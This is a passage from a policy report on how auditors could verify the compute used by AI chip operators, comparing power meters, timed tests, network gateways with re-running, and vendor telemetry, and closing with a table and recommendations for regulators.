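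Baker and colleagues see no simple way to derive FLOP from power. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation also varies with things the operator controls.

A power meter can help an auditor detect a false report even when every hash and signature is correct, as in the example of a driver that passed on only a quarter of the real tensor activity. The meter would have shown chips drawing nearly full power while they supposedly did very little arithmetic. Work that waits on memory can look similar, so the mismatch would give the auditor good reason to ask questions but would not prove the report false.

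The number of sensors depends on the precision the auditor wants. One per chip would mean 10,000 for this operator and millions worldwide. One per rack, at 32 chips to a rack, would mean about 310 for this operator but produce larger errors. The auditor would also have to make sure that nobody moves or bypasses the sensors. Power meters are a mature technology, but the models for interpreting their readings are still at the research stage.

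### What the vendor could still add

Auditors can do most of this without the vendor, but its information would often save them work or reduce their errors.

**Disclosure is useful for timed tests.** The auditor has to know how fast an idle chip responds. It can measure this on a test chip, but the vendor's true peak rates would show whether the test used the chip's full capacity.

The vendor's help is unnecessary for a gateway because the outside connections use Ethernet, a public standard. The auditor instead depends on the operator to store the data and hand over any encryption keys.

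Tapping the links between chips requires the vendor's help. These links are proprietary, and some of the hardware is in the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that capturing all the traffic would require hardware changes, so the vendor would have to supply both the specifications and some engineering.

An auditor can repeat a job on the same model of chip without knowing how the chip rounds, but needs the rounding details to repeat it on other hardware. Researchers have already modeled NVIDIA's matrix circuits, though documentation from NVIDIA would be quicker and more reliable.

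The vendor's help is useful for cross-checks that use power meters. The vendor could supply the expected power for each kind of work and the most arithmetic a chip can do per unit of energy. An auditor could also measure typical values on its own chips, though it might not find the most efficient setting.

These answers assume an honest vendor. An auditor who doesn't trust the vendor has to measure peak rates and power anyway, so disclosure would mainly help the auditor decide what to test.

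| | Vendor's telemetry and attestation | Timed tests | Gateway and re-running | Power meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust required | The vendor's keys and firmware, and the operator's software | The auditor's clock, and a known speed for the chip | Each side's own equipment, and guards on the building | The meters and their wiring |
| Precision | Utilisation within 2 or 3 points in tests | Shows that a chip is busy or its memory full, but gives no FLOP | High for sampled records, if they can be reproduced | Good for idle chips, poor for FLOP |
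| Exposure of secrets | From one total to detailed readings | Very little | The auditor gets hashes and verdicts, but the operator must store everything | Some, as patterns can reveal the kind of work |
| Cost | Low, as the counters exist | Little equipment, but lost speed or memory | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | One meter per rack or per chip |
| Readiness | Counters work today, but a tamper-proof path for readings doesn't exist | Laboratory tests on individual GPUs | A design made largely of existing parts | Meters exist, but methods of interpretation are experimental |

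A national regulator would get the most from combining the first and last columns. Meters on each rack cost little, and an operator that falsified its telemetry would have to keep the false readings consistent with an electricity record it didn't control. Cankaya similarly argues for using several imperfect checks together, because a cheat has to get past all of them every time to stay hidden. Rival states would do better with the gateway and re-running, because only they could show what the chips were computing without relying on the vendor. Somebody would first have to build the gateway and let skilled attackers test it.
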